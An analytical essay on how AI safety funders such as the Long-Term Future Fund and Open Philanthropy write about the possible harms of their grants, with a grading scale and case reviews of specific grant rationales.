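# How published AI safety grant rationales discuss downside risks

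## What a grant rationale is and what counts as a downside risk

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Much of its money comes from philanthropy. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide where that money goes, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some of them publish grant rationales, which are a funder's or evaluator's reasons for making a particular grant. A rationale can be anything from one sentence in a list to an essay of several pages.

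Large foundations rarely publish such reasons. In an early post on the challenges of transparency, Open Philanthropy recalled that the founders of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, had wondered why foundations with large staffs wrote so little about the thinking behind their giving. Four funders of AI safety work have written more than most. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is far larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the judgements of several evaluators, and Manifund runs a website where individuals give away budgets that donors have entrusted to them.

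Donors read rationales to decide whether a fund deserves their money, and applicants read them to learn what a fund supports. Other funders are also an intended audience. In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy, which he then led, wanted to give other philanthropists something to think about. Manifund gives accountability as a reason for publishing, since a public writeup lets outsiders comment on a decision and builds a track record for whoever made it. The grantee often reads a rationale before any of these audiences.

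### Evidence about reasoning, with gaps

A grant rationale is evidence about a funder's reasoning because somebody close to the decision thought those reasons worth stating. It is not a full record of that reasoning, and the funders have been fairly open about why.

Karnofsky described a growing gap between the reasons Open Philanthropy had for its beliefs and the reasons it could share efficiently. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy took him more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline. He announced that Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Program officers, who recommend grants, used to write one document for both colleagues and the public, but other staff now wrote the public grant pages separately. Publishing some information was also risky. Opponents could use a published plan to anticipate a grantee's moves, and work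 on AI risk could make the organisation look alarmist or hostile to technology.

In an older page, *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*, Open Philanthropy promised to share its hopes and reservations but did not promise a complete account. A reservation is any doubt the writer of a rationale states, whether about failure or about harm. Open Philanthropy accepted a grantee's discomfort with what it would want to share as one reason for writing little.

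The Long-Term Future Fund gives grantees a similar say over its payout reports, which periodically describe its grants to the public. According to *Long-Term Future Fund: December 2021 grant recommendations*, the fund showed every report to grantees before publishing it, and left two grants out of that one at the applicants' request. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues report in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* that over eleven months, 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked for anonymity, and another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked for no public report.

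The length of a grant rationale is a poor guide to how much thought went into it. Habryka explained in *Long-Term Future Fund: November 2019 short grant writeups* that the entries were short because the fund's managers had run out of time to write longer ones. But a rationale can also be short because the investigation was limited. Zvi (2025), who had served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three rounds, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, even though he had worked well beyond the required hours, and had to rely on heuristics. He also offered to remove any organisation from his published list on request, for any reason. So when a rationale doesn't mention some harm, readers can seldom tell from the text alone whether nobody considered it or somebody considered it and left it out.

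### Failure, a better use, and harm

Grant rationales often express reservations about quite different things in the same paragraph. To distinguish them, suppose a fund pays an engineer $60,000 for six months' work on a program that searches for prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. She plans to publish the program.

A downside risk is the chance that a grant leaves the world worse than no grant would have. Here, the downside risk is that attackers use the published program to do damage they could not have done before. Two other disappointing outcomes are not downside risks. The applicant may find nothing new, in which case the grant has failed and the fund has lost $60,000, but the world is otherwise much the same. Or her program may work, but another applicant would have done more good with the same money.

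Some made-up numbers show how the three can come apart. Let the evaluator put a 70 percent chance on no result, worth 0; a 25 percent chance on developers fixing real weaknesses, worth +10 in some unit of benefit; and a 5 percent chance on attackers gaining more than developers do, worth −20. The expected value is

0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = +1.5.

The grant is worth making if the only alternative is no grant, even though failure is by far the most likely outcome and the downside risk is 5 percent. If a rival project at the same price has an expected value of +3, the money is better spent there. If the bad outcome were three times as bad, at −60 instead of −20, the expected value would fall to −0.5, and the fund should decline even without a rival project, although the chance of harm would still be only 5 percent.

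A net-negative grant is one whose harms outweigh its benefits, but the term needs to specify whether the grant is judged beforehand or afterwards. With a bad outcome of −20, the engineer's grant has a positive expected value beforehand. If the 5 percent case happens, the grant will be net-negative when judged afterwards, even though nobody reasoned badly.

Grantmakers do much of this weighing without writing it down. In a comment under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one evaluator described comparing grants head to head, often implicitly, more than making rough calculations. The comparison was with a "breakeven" grant, one just good enough to fund. If the breakeven grant costs $30,000, the engineer's costs twice as much, so the evaluator asks whether two breakeven grants would be better in expectation than hers. In this comparison, any harm from her grant is subtracted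 from its value. If a rationale gives only the outcome ("above our bar"), readers can't tell whether the evaluator subtracted anything for harm.

Outsiders also can't tell from a refusal alone whether the funder expected harm or saw a better use for its resources. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to leave room for the most important bets. This reason doesn't imply that the rejected proposals would cause harm.

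### Paths of indirect harm

Indirect harm is damage that a grant does through side effects rather than through its stated purpose. For AI safety grants there are at least eight paths to look for:

- Faster AI progress: a safety project produces a technique that also makes AI systems more powerful, and developers adopt it for that reason.
- Lost reputation for the field: a grantee behaves badly or publishes shoddy work, and outsiders come to trust other safety researchers less.
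- Political backlash: a funded campaign provokes organised opposition or ties safety to one party, and legislators reject measures they might have passed.
- Spread of dangerous information: a researcher publishes details of an attack or a weapon in order to warn people, and somebody uses them.
- People or money drawn from better work: a grant makes a project look promising, and researchers or other donors leave something more useful to join it.
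- A spoiled line of research: a weak researcher or a confusing framing gives a good idea a bad name, and abler people stay away from it.
- False reassurance: a test or a partial fix makes a system look safer than it is, and its developers go faster than they otherwise would.
- Harm to the grantee or to people around them: a grant draws someone out of a stable job or gives an abusive person authority over others, and somebody suffers for it.

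In AI safety, a capabilities externality is a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful or makes them arrive sooner.

The risk that a grant draws people or money away from other work resembles the concern that the money had a better use, but that concern compares the grant with another grant from the same budget. Drawing people away is a harm even compared with leaving the budget unspent, because if nobody had funded the engineer, she might have stayed in a job where she did more good.

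Reputational risks also need careful classification, because a funder may be worried mainly about itself. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, some of the Long-Term Future Fund's most exciting grants created legal complications or reputational risks for its host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and for effective altruism, the wider movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Damage to the movement's reputation counts as a downside risk because it can hinder people who had nothing to do with the grant, whereas a legal bill for the host is an ordinary business expense.

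In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that AI's growing economic importance had brought well-funded opposition to many safety efforts, and they thought it crucial to keep support for such efforts bipartisan. They also cited a doubt their colleague Luke Muehlhauser had raised in 2020 about whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. A grant for such regulation could therefore achieve its aim and still do harm. This is a downside risk but not an indirect harm, because the harm would come from achieving the grant's stated purpose, so a reader who looks only for side effects will miss it.

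### A five-level scale

Rationales fall into five grades according to how fully they discuss a harm they mention. The example sentences below all concern the engineer's grant and the harm that attackers might use her program.

| Grade | What the writer does | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does not mention the harm | "Her references are strong, though six months may be too short to finish the program." |
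| Named | Mentions the harm and gives no reasoning about it | "Attackers could also make use of the program." |
| Argued | Gives a reason to think the harm likely or unlikely, grave or slight | "Attackers could use the program, but similar ones already circulate, so we expect hers to add little." |
| Acted on | Reports that the harm changed the amount, set a condition or stopped the grant | "Because attackers could use the program, we are paying on condition that she shows it to the affected developers ninety days before she publishes it." |
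| Quantified | Attaches a number to the harm's probability or size | "We put the chance that attackers gain more from the program than developers do at about 5 percent." |

The sentence for "absent" contains a reservation, but only about failure. A rationale can include many candid doubts and still not mention harm.

Each grade applies to one harm in one text, so a rationale may contain an argument about reputation and nothing about dangerous information. The grades measure the written discussion, so a small harm can get a higher grade than a grave one. "Acted on" is strict, and a funder who expresses serious worry but pays the full sum without conditions has only argued. Refusing a grant is the plainest way to act on a harm, but refusals will mostly leave no rationale, because a rationale by definition concerns a grant that somebody made.

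A text can be graded "quantified" without being graded "acted on", because a writer can state a probability without changing anything in response. A text that does both gets both grades. Numbers for harm would be surprising when the funder puts few numbers on the benefits. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less informative when the goal is something like reducing the chance of a global catastrophe, and that it relies more on qualitative comparison and ranking for such grants.

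### The four funders

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as part of EA Funds, which the Centre for Effective Altruism hosts. Donors supply the money, and a team of fund managers decides which grants to make. Most of the managers spend most of their working time on research, policy or running organisations. Grants tend to be small. The 38 grantees who asked for anonymity or for no report in the eleven months to March 2024 received an average of about $35,000. The fund's record consists of its payout reports and the discussions beneath them. By late 2026 its managers had decided to close the fund and were spending its remaining balance of about $3.7 million, a quarter of it on a seed grant to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

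Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was built around the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, remains its largest funding partner. In *Grantmaking for AI safety*, 80,000 Hours called it the largest funder in the field and disclosed that it is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, more than $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. It committed slightly more than the 2025 total in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Staff investigate and approve the grants, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the main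 investigator. Under the policy that Karnofsky set out in 2016, Coefficient Giving publishes a database with the date, amount and recipient of most grants, and a detailed account of some.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the S-process to turn valuations from several evaluators, called recommenders, into grant amounts. The funders choose how far to defer to each recommender. The main funder is Jaan Tallinn, whom Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes as a Skype co-founder and AI safety advocate. The S-process has distributed over $100 million, including money from another programme, Lightspeed Grants. The fund publishes tables of its recommendations, and a few recommenders, including Zvi, publish their own accounts. In late 2026 a new platform, Lightcone Commons, also used the S-process algorithm. It expected to give out $15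 million to $25 million in its first round, and the participating funders included Tallinn and Moskovitz. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspected that both men's wealth depends heavily on how well AI does.

Manifund leaves the decision to regrantors, people who each receive an individual, donor-funded budget to grant at their own discretion. Manifund can veto a grant but strongly defers to the regrantor. It publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the project description, the amount and the regrantor's writeup. For grants unsuited to publication, it recommends other funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, so some of the most sensitive cases will never appear on its site. In November 2026, Manifund was also hosting *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants that draws on public sources.

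## Long-Term Future Fund reports to 2021: reasons given grant by grant

In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund received about 100 applications and recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. Its April 2019 report, *Long-Term Future Fund*, gives reasons for each grant, ranging from two sentences to several pages. Readers left more than 180 comments, and Oliver Habryka, who had written most of the entries, answered many of them. Two years later, he was the only 2019 manager still on the team. The fund's *May 2021* report covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, and its *July 2021* report, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives reasons for 18 more, worth $982,469.

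Statements in this section that something is missing from a report apply to the full April 2019 and July 2021 reports, but only to the entries by Adam Gleave, Asya Bergal and Jonas Vollmer in the May 2021 report.

### How votes became published reasons

In the 2019 round, every manager and two advisers scored applications in a shared spreadsheet. Habryka explained in the comments that scores ran from −5 to +5, positive if the scorer thought the grant was a good idea and negative if they thought it was a bad one. Anyone with a conflict of interest abstained. The managers then discussed every application that had at least one supporter, spoke to references and applicants, and revised their votes. Almost every grant they made ended with at least two fairly strong supporters and a total score above 3, though Habryka did not describe that total as a required minimum.

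Such a total gives little information about harm. Suppose five managers vote +4, +3, +2, 0 and −5. The total is 4, as high as for many grants that were funded, even though one manager thinks the idea is about as bad as an idea can be. That manager could give the same −5 whether they expected the grant to harm other people or only to waste money.

Some managers also objected that the method favoured applications everybody found vaguely good over those somebody was excited about. In the second half of the review they tried a different method. Each manager proposed grants worth 15 percent of the budget, which went ahead mostly at that manager's discretion unless a colleague vetoed them. Each also made further proposals worth 45 percent, which the fund added together, making grants until the money ran out. The fund adopted this method, though it added only one grant and dropped only one. A veto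 is better than adding up proposals at stopping a grant whose danger only one manager has noticed. Habryka did not report whether anybody used the veto. Elsewhere in the thread he argued that a group of grantmakers needs at least three members to catch a grant's possible downsides.

Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund still gave applications numerical scores in 2021. Four of the six gave the maximum score to John Wentworth, who had applied for $35,000 to study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the fund, one manager gave him a lower score and one did not score him. Managers with a conflict of interest took no part in the vote or the final discussion.

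In 2019, the manager most excited about a grant wrote its entry if they had time. Under that rule, readers learned of a colleague's fear of harm only if the grant's keenest supporter mentioned it. In 2021, each entry still appeared under one manager's name.

Habryka also rejected some applications in 2019 because they might cause harm, though he did not name them. One of his common reasons for rejection was that a plan's most likely result was good, but it might have negative consequences the applicant had not considered. He rejected such plans when he did not think he could make the applicant understand the danger without a great deal of work.

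He was blunter about applicants the managers did not know. Their applications often needed another 5 to 10 hours of interviews and references, and without that work he expected the average grant to be net negative. He did not say what the harm would be. He may also have been counting the fund's money and staff time, which he put at roughly $2,000 a grant, so the remark is weak evidence that he thought most unvetted projects would harm anyone.

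### Nine grants and the harms their authors mentioned

In each of the AI-related grants below, the author at least mentions harm that the grant might do.

| Grantee and amount | Author and round | Harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannes Heidecke, for AI Safety Camp, $25,000 | Habryka, April 2019 | Conflict or harassment at the camp; able people put off the field; a weak centre for European research | Argued |
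| Alex Turner, $30,000 | Habryka, April 2019 | Attention drawn from better approaches; doubtful assumptions brought into the field | Argued |
| Robert Miles, $39,000 | Habryka, April 2019 | Safety turned into a tribal or political issue | Argued |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, $50,000 | Habryka, April 2019 | Too much money unsettles the organisation and the field around it | Argued |
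| Orpheus Lummis, $10,000 | Habryka, April 2019 | Unspecified "large negative consequences" | Named |
| Anton Korinek, $71,500 | Bergal, May 2021 | Ideas about the long-term future misrepresented to students | Argued |
| Aryeh Englander, $100,000 | Hubinger, July 2021 | Useful work left undone during a PhD | Argued |
| Dan Hendrycks, $10,000 | Hubinger, July 2021 | Contestants' time drawn from better projects | Argued |
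| Andrei Alexandru, $27,645 | Hubinger, July 2021 | Unspecified bad effect on the field | Named |

None of them reaches "acted on". The managers gave some grantees less than they might have because they doubted how useful the grants would be, not because of downside risks. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000, largely because Habryka worried that nobody worked on it full-time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does theoretical research on alignment, got only $50,000 because its finances were already solid.

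Habryka was torn about giving MIRI more money. He thought that if a few organisations do most of the good, a fund should keep backing its best guesses for longer than funders usually do. But he also thought a large sum could make an organisation hire too fast or lose focus, attract people who want to exploit it, make competition inside it fiercer, and harm the wider field. He ended by saying he was confused about the question.

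Habryka worried that Alex Turner's research itself might mislead people. Turner, a doctoral student, was working on impact measures, ways to stop an AI system from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the mathematics and asked for criticism early, but he expected impact measures to bring little progress on the core problems, and various researchers agreed. Others whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work. He wrote that without their endorsement he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, because he would have feared diverting attention from more promising approaches and diluting the field with dubious philosophical assumptions.

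That comes close to "acted on", but the endorsements settled the matter and Habryka reported no change to the money or the terms. He said other people were better placed to judge the research, but did not claim it would be harmless if his low opinion of it was right. He also asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked and not of the research direction. This was a small precaution against the harm he had described, since funding a line of research can draw attention to it.

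Two of the grants paid people to explain AI to a wider public, and in both cases the fund's writer, Habryka for one and Bergal for the other, answered the worry about harm by pointing to the grantee's care. Robert Miles made videos about alignment that averaged about 20,000 views on his own channel. Habryka was glad that Miles presented safety as a set of technical problems rather than a quarrel between good and bad researchers, and that he asked researchers which ideas needed better explanations. He did not expect Miles to take unilateral action. Anton Korinek, an economist, was preparing a free online course on the economics of AI powerful enough to transform society. Only part of it dealt with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Bergal saw a risk that such a course would misrepresent longtermist ideas to broaden their appeal, putting off people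 who would have agreed with them and attracting people who did not really understand them. She thought this unlikely because Korinek struck her as careful, and she had some evidence, having skimmed the course materials and watched parts of the lectures. Neither she nor Habryka discussed how bad the damage would be if they had misjudged the person.

Evan Hubinger wrote the three entries from July 2021, which are shorter. Aryeh Englander wanted to go half-time at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which works closely with the US government, to take a PhD in AI. Hubinger called the grant "quite marginal" and said it could turn out to be a bad idea because Englander would do less work at the laboratory, some of which might have been directly useful, and would put years into a degree with little name recognition elsewhere. The lost work is a downside risk, not just a poor use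 of money, because Englander would have done that work without the grant. In the grant's favour, Englander told Hubinger that the laboratory valued PhDs so highly that he could not lead a safety project without one, and that he planned to stay there.

The grant to Dan Hendrycks was for a competition to build better measures of a population's happiness. Hubinger thought the downside was "pretty minimal" and consisted mostly of the time people would spend on the competition instead of other projects. He hoped nobody would enter unless they thought it was worth their time. He had no strong case for the benefits and deferred to Hendrycks's track record, so the decision depended heavily on the harm being small. Hendrycks eventually did not take the grant. Andrei Alexandru wanted to take a master's degree in machine learning, and Hubinger wrote that he saw no strongly negative signs suggesting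 Alexandru would harm the field. He did not say what signs he had looked for or what kind of harm he had in mind.

Orpheus Lummis's grant touches on the worry that safety money speeds up AI, but here the risk of speeding up AI was a reason to fund the work. Lummis wanted to study AI safety and deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, before starting a PhD in machine learning. Habryka thought that people on a conventional academic path could easily go straight into research that makes AI more capable. He was not certain, but he generally considered such research harmful, even when people concerned about safety did it. Time for independent study would let Lummis think first about what their work might lead to.

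So Habryka presented faster AI progress as something the grant might help to prevent. But Lummis also planned to program important reinforcement learning algorithms from scratch, and the PhD could have led into the research that worried Habryka, a possibility Habryka did not discuss. He wrote only that the grant itself seemed unlikely to have large negative consequences. That and its small size made him comfortable with less checking than usual. He gave much the same assurance about two other grants in the round. These assurances show that he had thought about harm, but he did not specify which harms he had considered.

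### The AI Safety Camp

Habryka discussed harm at greatest length in his entry on the AI Safety Camp. Its participants worked in groups online for several weeks and then met for nine days of intensive research. Johannes Heidecke was raising money for the third camp, near Madrid. Habryka had heard good things from former participants but was not sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps.

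He began with the shortage of opportunities to work on alignment in Europe. This shortage made the camp more valuable but also more dangerous, because alignment work on the continent might come to center on the camp and the people around it. If they were not good enough, European research could suffer for a long time. A mediocre camp would do less damage in a region that had several others.

Habryka also wrote that long residential events are hard to run and that conflict at them can do damage out of proportion to its cause. Reviews of past camps suggested that disputes had already affected many participants badly. The organisers seemed to have thought a lot about this, but he still considered a more serious conflict the most likely way for the grant to have large negative consequences. He also thought some people would inevitably not get along with the organisers or other participants and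 would need another way to meet people working on alignment. He wanted the organisers to think about how to provide one.

The entry also includes concerns from Nicole Ross, who worked on a separate grants programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism and had also considered funding the camp. She and Habryka agreed that the Long-Term Future Fund should make the grant and include her concerns in the announcement. One was that the camp might put off people who would have been very good for the field, either because they had a bad experience or because they were much more talented than the other participants and formed a low opinion of it. Another was that someone might be sexually harassed at the camp, which would hurt that person and could also damage the field's reputation. Ross thought the organisers might benefit from more support or advice in handling such cases.

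Habryka still thought the grant was a good bet, because the camp's effects seemed "very likely to be positive" and its financial cost was small compared with the good he expected from it. This is the weakest step in the argument, because he weighed the benefits against the money but not against the harms he had just described. As the engineer's grant in the first section showed, even a 5 percent chance of harm can make a grant a bad bet if the harm is large enough. Habryka probably thought the worst cases were too unlikely or too mild for that, but he didn't say how likely or severe they were.

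He also reported no condition on the money, even though Ross's remark about support suggested an obvious one. He wrote only that he would want to engage with the organisers a fair bit more before recommending a renewal. The fund later gave the camp another $85,000, in the round it reported in May 2021. None of the readers who commented in 2019 discussed the camp's risks.

### What readers objected to

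Readers argued about harm mostly in response to a grant less closely connected to AI. Mikhail Yagudin received $28,000 to give participants in two mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky that teaches scientific reasoning. Habryka later explained that he favoured mathematicians partly because their skills seemed relevant to alignment. In his entry on the grant, he wrote that anyone trying to change the course of young people's lives must respect their autonomy and not put social pressure on them. He expected the olympiads' organisers to have experience protecting minors, and thought the downside was relatively limited.

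One reader challenged that estimate and saw a significant risk to reputation. Someone, apparently Habryka, asked what kind of risk the reader meant, given that the organisers had read the book themselves and were keen to hand it out. A second reader said that some students would find the book badly written or look down on fan fiction, and would then think less of effective altruism. The answer was that the books would come without any explicit reference to the movement, that many olympiad participants already knew the novel, and that little would be lost if some students came to dislike it.

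Another reader worried less about the books than about the public announcement, and thought the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. On this view, publishing the rationale would do harm whatever happened to the books. A fourth reader argued similarly that newcomers would lose faith in effective altruism if they read such thin reasoning for such an odd purchase. The same reader suggested introductions to the movement as better gifts, but Habryka answered that it would be "actively bad" to try to persuade high-school students to join.

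The comments also include a rare public explanation of doubts about an unfunded application, from the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave free accommodation to people working on effective altruism projects. Habryka posted the feedback he had sent to the hotel's founder, Greg, with Greg's permission. He thought the hotel was more likely to be net negative than most projects he had recommended, though he saw no significant chance that it would be hugely net negative. He thought its founders had been too eager for press coverage, which could attract people who only wanted free resources. He also worried that many residents would be young, dedicated and looking for guidance, which would make them easy targets for anyone seeking influence over them. People who had failed to get jobs or grants elsewhere might also form an isolated group in conflict with the rest of the movement.

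Greg replied that the press had come uninvited. *The Economist* had gone ahead after he asked for more time, a *Times* journalist had come to the door instead of phoning, and the hotel had since turned down about 20 requests. Habryka then marked his own point about the media as mostly false, although he still thought something had gone wrong there. Greg also said that the residents' average age was about 28 and that they kept in touch with the wider movement, but he agreed that people seeking too much influence were a danger. By then Habryka leaned towards funding the hotel for a year.

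Another reader worried that the hotel vetted its guests too little and might support people who accidentally did harm. Habryka was hesitant about stricter vetting because a high bar could take away the security that lets people attempt risky projects or criticise powerful institutions. The reader narrowed the proposal to gradual improvements in vetting. Both this exchange and the one with Greg changed someone's mind about a harm, and both were possible only because Habryka had written down his fears.

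### Who wrote about harm

In the 2019 entries, only Habryka discussed harm that a grant might cause. He wrote 15 of the 23 and said he would try to give his real reasons, including his biggest hesitations. Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu wrote the other eight. Zhu recommended three independent researchers at $30,000 each and gave nearly the same reasons each time, that he found their directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. Wage's entries are brief and almost entirely about merit. When he funded a meeting of biotechnologists, amateur biologists and biosecurity researchers, he added that the fund had put the organiser in touch with experienced people who could help make sure it went well. He did not say whether this was a precaution against participants spreading dangerous knowledge or just help with running an event.

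Habryka may not have been the only cautious manager. The managers had different amounts of time to write, and one person's theoretical research may have fewer ways to do harm than a residential camp. Even Habryka's only entry in the July 2021 report, on $80,000 for Alex Flint's alignment research, is almost entirely praise. He did warn that the field might replace its hard problems with easier ones that bring prestige sooner, but he expected Flint's work to counteract this.

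Gleave stated a main concern in each of his four entries in May 2021, in each case that the grant might fail or be a poor use of money. He said the main risk of funding David Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge was that unrestricted money might go to a student the fund would not have chosen. He also estimated a chance of about 25 percent that an anonymous doctoral student would not move to directly relevant research within three years, in which case he would regret the grant. Because this is the probability of a disappointing result rather than of harm, the entry does not count as "quantified" on the five-level scale.

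In the same entry, Gleave makes a more general argument about harm to the field. He would rather have 10 researchers who each produce 1.1 units of research than 11 who each produce 1 unit. Both groups produce 11 units, so his preference is based entirely on side effects. A larger field spends more effort on communication, and its reputation, which affects who joins later, depends partly on the average researcher. By this reasoning, funding a weak researcher can do harm even if the work contains no mistakes. Gleave used the argument to justify paying more to make existing researchers productive, not to warn about any applicant.

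Vollmer weighed a grant outside AI by listing reasons for and against it. Josh Jacobson was to study ways of protecting the health and safety of people working on longtermist projects, with up to $53,000 from the fund. Vollmer feared that reports on personal risks would make readers needlessly anxious and lead organisations to spend too much on prevention. As an example he estimated a 2 percent yearly chance of an earthquake in San Francisco, which would kill 0.03 percent of the population, with 30 percent of those deaths preventable:

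0.02 × 0.0003 × 0.30 = 0.0000018.

Precautions could therefore prevent only about two deaths per million people a year. Vollmer cited anxiety and wasted time as harms but did not quantify them. The committee paid the grant in two instalments, which he attributed to the size of the request and doubts about the project's long-term success.

In the July report of Bergal and colleagues, Hubinger raised a possible harm in three of his six entries. Bergal's closest equivalent concerned a Swiss summer programme on existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival or future. The programme had offered places to four extra students without being sure it could pay them, and Bergal thought that leaving some participants unpaid could create an unhealthy atmosphere. The fund's $11,094 grant removed that risk, so the harm would have come from refusing the grant.

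### Harms that did not appear

Two indirect harms from the first section, the spread of dangerous information and false reassurance, do not appear in these entries as possible effects of a grant. Daniel Eth came closest to discussing the first in May 2021, when he praised the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, for understanding information hazards, but he offered this as evidence of the quality of its work. On false reassurance, Zhu wrote in 2019 that competition would tempt developers to persuade themselves that their systems were safe, and he funded Anand Srinivasan to look for provable statements about what a system can and cannot do. He did not consider that a proof based on a wrong assumption could give developers the same false confidence.

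Faster AI progress appears only as a harm that Lummis's grant might help to avoid. No author discussed it as a possible effect of a grant, even where the work made that a natural question. Kai Sandbrink received $4,950 towards a doctorate on improving reinforcement learning algorithms with ideas from cognitive science. Gleave discussed whether this would make AI systems more robust, but not whether it might make them more capable. The anonymous student he funded in May 2021 was considering research on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power. Gleave valued the subject for its connection with forecasting, and did not mention that developers can also use such laws to plan more capable systems.

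Political harm is nearly absent too. The only clear reference to it in connection with an AI grant is Habryka's praise of Miles for keeping safety out of politics. In July 2021 the fund gave $177,000 to help set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as a nonprofit independent of the University of Oxford. Because the centre was meant to train people for AI policy and support research, the rationale could have considered political opposition or advice that makes policy worse. The risk Bergal named was that the centre would lose some of the academic prestige that had helped it recruit.

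## Long-Term Future Fund reports from 2022 to the fund's closure

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, about seven times as many grants as its May and July 2021 reports covered together. Money then became scarcer. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund paid 141 grants worth $5.36 million over the next eleven months. Excluding applications it rejected at first glance, the fund approved about 24 percent, compared with 50 percent in the earlier period.

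### Reasons for one grant in twenty

The managers no longer explained every grant. In both reports, about one grant in twenty has a written rationale, and most of the others have only a short statement of purpose.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid grants | 327 | 141 |
| Written rationale | 15 | 7 |
| One-line purpose only | about 250 | about 120 |
| Left out at the grantee's request | 52 | 13 |

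The rows do not add up exactly to the totals. For example, three of the 15 rationales concern grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid.

Grantees usually wrote the one-line purposes in their applications, and managers occasionally adjusted them, as Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain. A purpose that leaves out a harm is therefore no evidence of what the managers thought about it. A few applicants mentioned danger. Nicholas Kees Dupuis received $120,000 in March 2023 to find ways of making language models useful for alignment research "without advancing capabilities". Quinn Dougherty received $9,000 in July 2022 for a workshop that would, among other things, assess how hazardous a new line of alignment research was. Neither purpose shows whether a manager had asked for such caution or found it convincing.

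In the 2023 report, five of the twelve grants of $150,000 or more have a rationale, a much higher share than among smaller grants. But the largest grant, $401,537 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, has only one line, as does the largest in the 2024 report, $275,000 to an anonymous grantee for a platform to study the inner workings of language models. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant for computing time has several paragraphs. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote all seven rationales in the 2024 report, chose grants the fund found interesting and warned that they were probably unrepresentative.

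In earlier rounds, a grant's strongest supporter usually wrote its entry. Zhang was the main evaluator of only some of the grants he described, and he reported colleagues' objections to them. The main evaluators reviewed his text before he published it.

### Harms in the highlighted AI grants

Six of the rationales for AI-related grants discuss a harm. In this section, a harm missing from the rationales is one that appears in none of the 22 in these two reports.

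| Grantee and amount | Author and report | Harm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner, $220,000 | Habryka, 2023 | Readers take formal results to be stronger than they are | Argued |
| Conjecture, $72,827 | Parikh, 2023 | More influence for an organisation whose leader's judgement he questioned | Argued |
| Jeffrey Ladish, for Palisade Research, $98,000 | Parikh, 2023 | Unspecified "downsides" of work related to policy | Argued |
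| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, $40,000 | Zhang, 2024 | Faster AI progress | Argued |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development, $99,330 | Zhang, 2024 | Newcomers put off the field | Argued |
| Gabriel Mukobi, $40,680 | Zhang, 2024 | Personal strain on the grantee | Argued |

As in the earlier reports, none of them reaches "acted on".

Thiergart and MacDiarmid's grant is the clearest case of a capabilities externality. They had worked on activation addition, which steers a language model by adding a chosen pattern of numbers to its internal state while it produces text. The grant paid for outside writers to help turn their online posts into academic papers. Zhang wrote that better steering could make AI systems more commercially viable and so speed up the development of more capable ones. He added that the same worry applied to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model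 on people's ratings of its answers, and to Constitutional AI, a related method from the AI company Anthropic. He and other managers had often struggled to decide whether to fund safety work with such side effects, and he called getting this right "still a work in progress". He guessed that the fund had decided correctly.

He did not say why he thought so. One possible reason is that the main results were already online, so the grant could add harm only by bringing them a wider academic readership. But he also listed that readership as a benefit, because he hoped the papers would draw mainstream machine learning researchers into alignment. Some of the same readers could use the technique to build better products.

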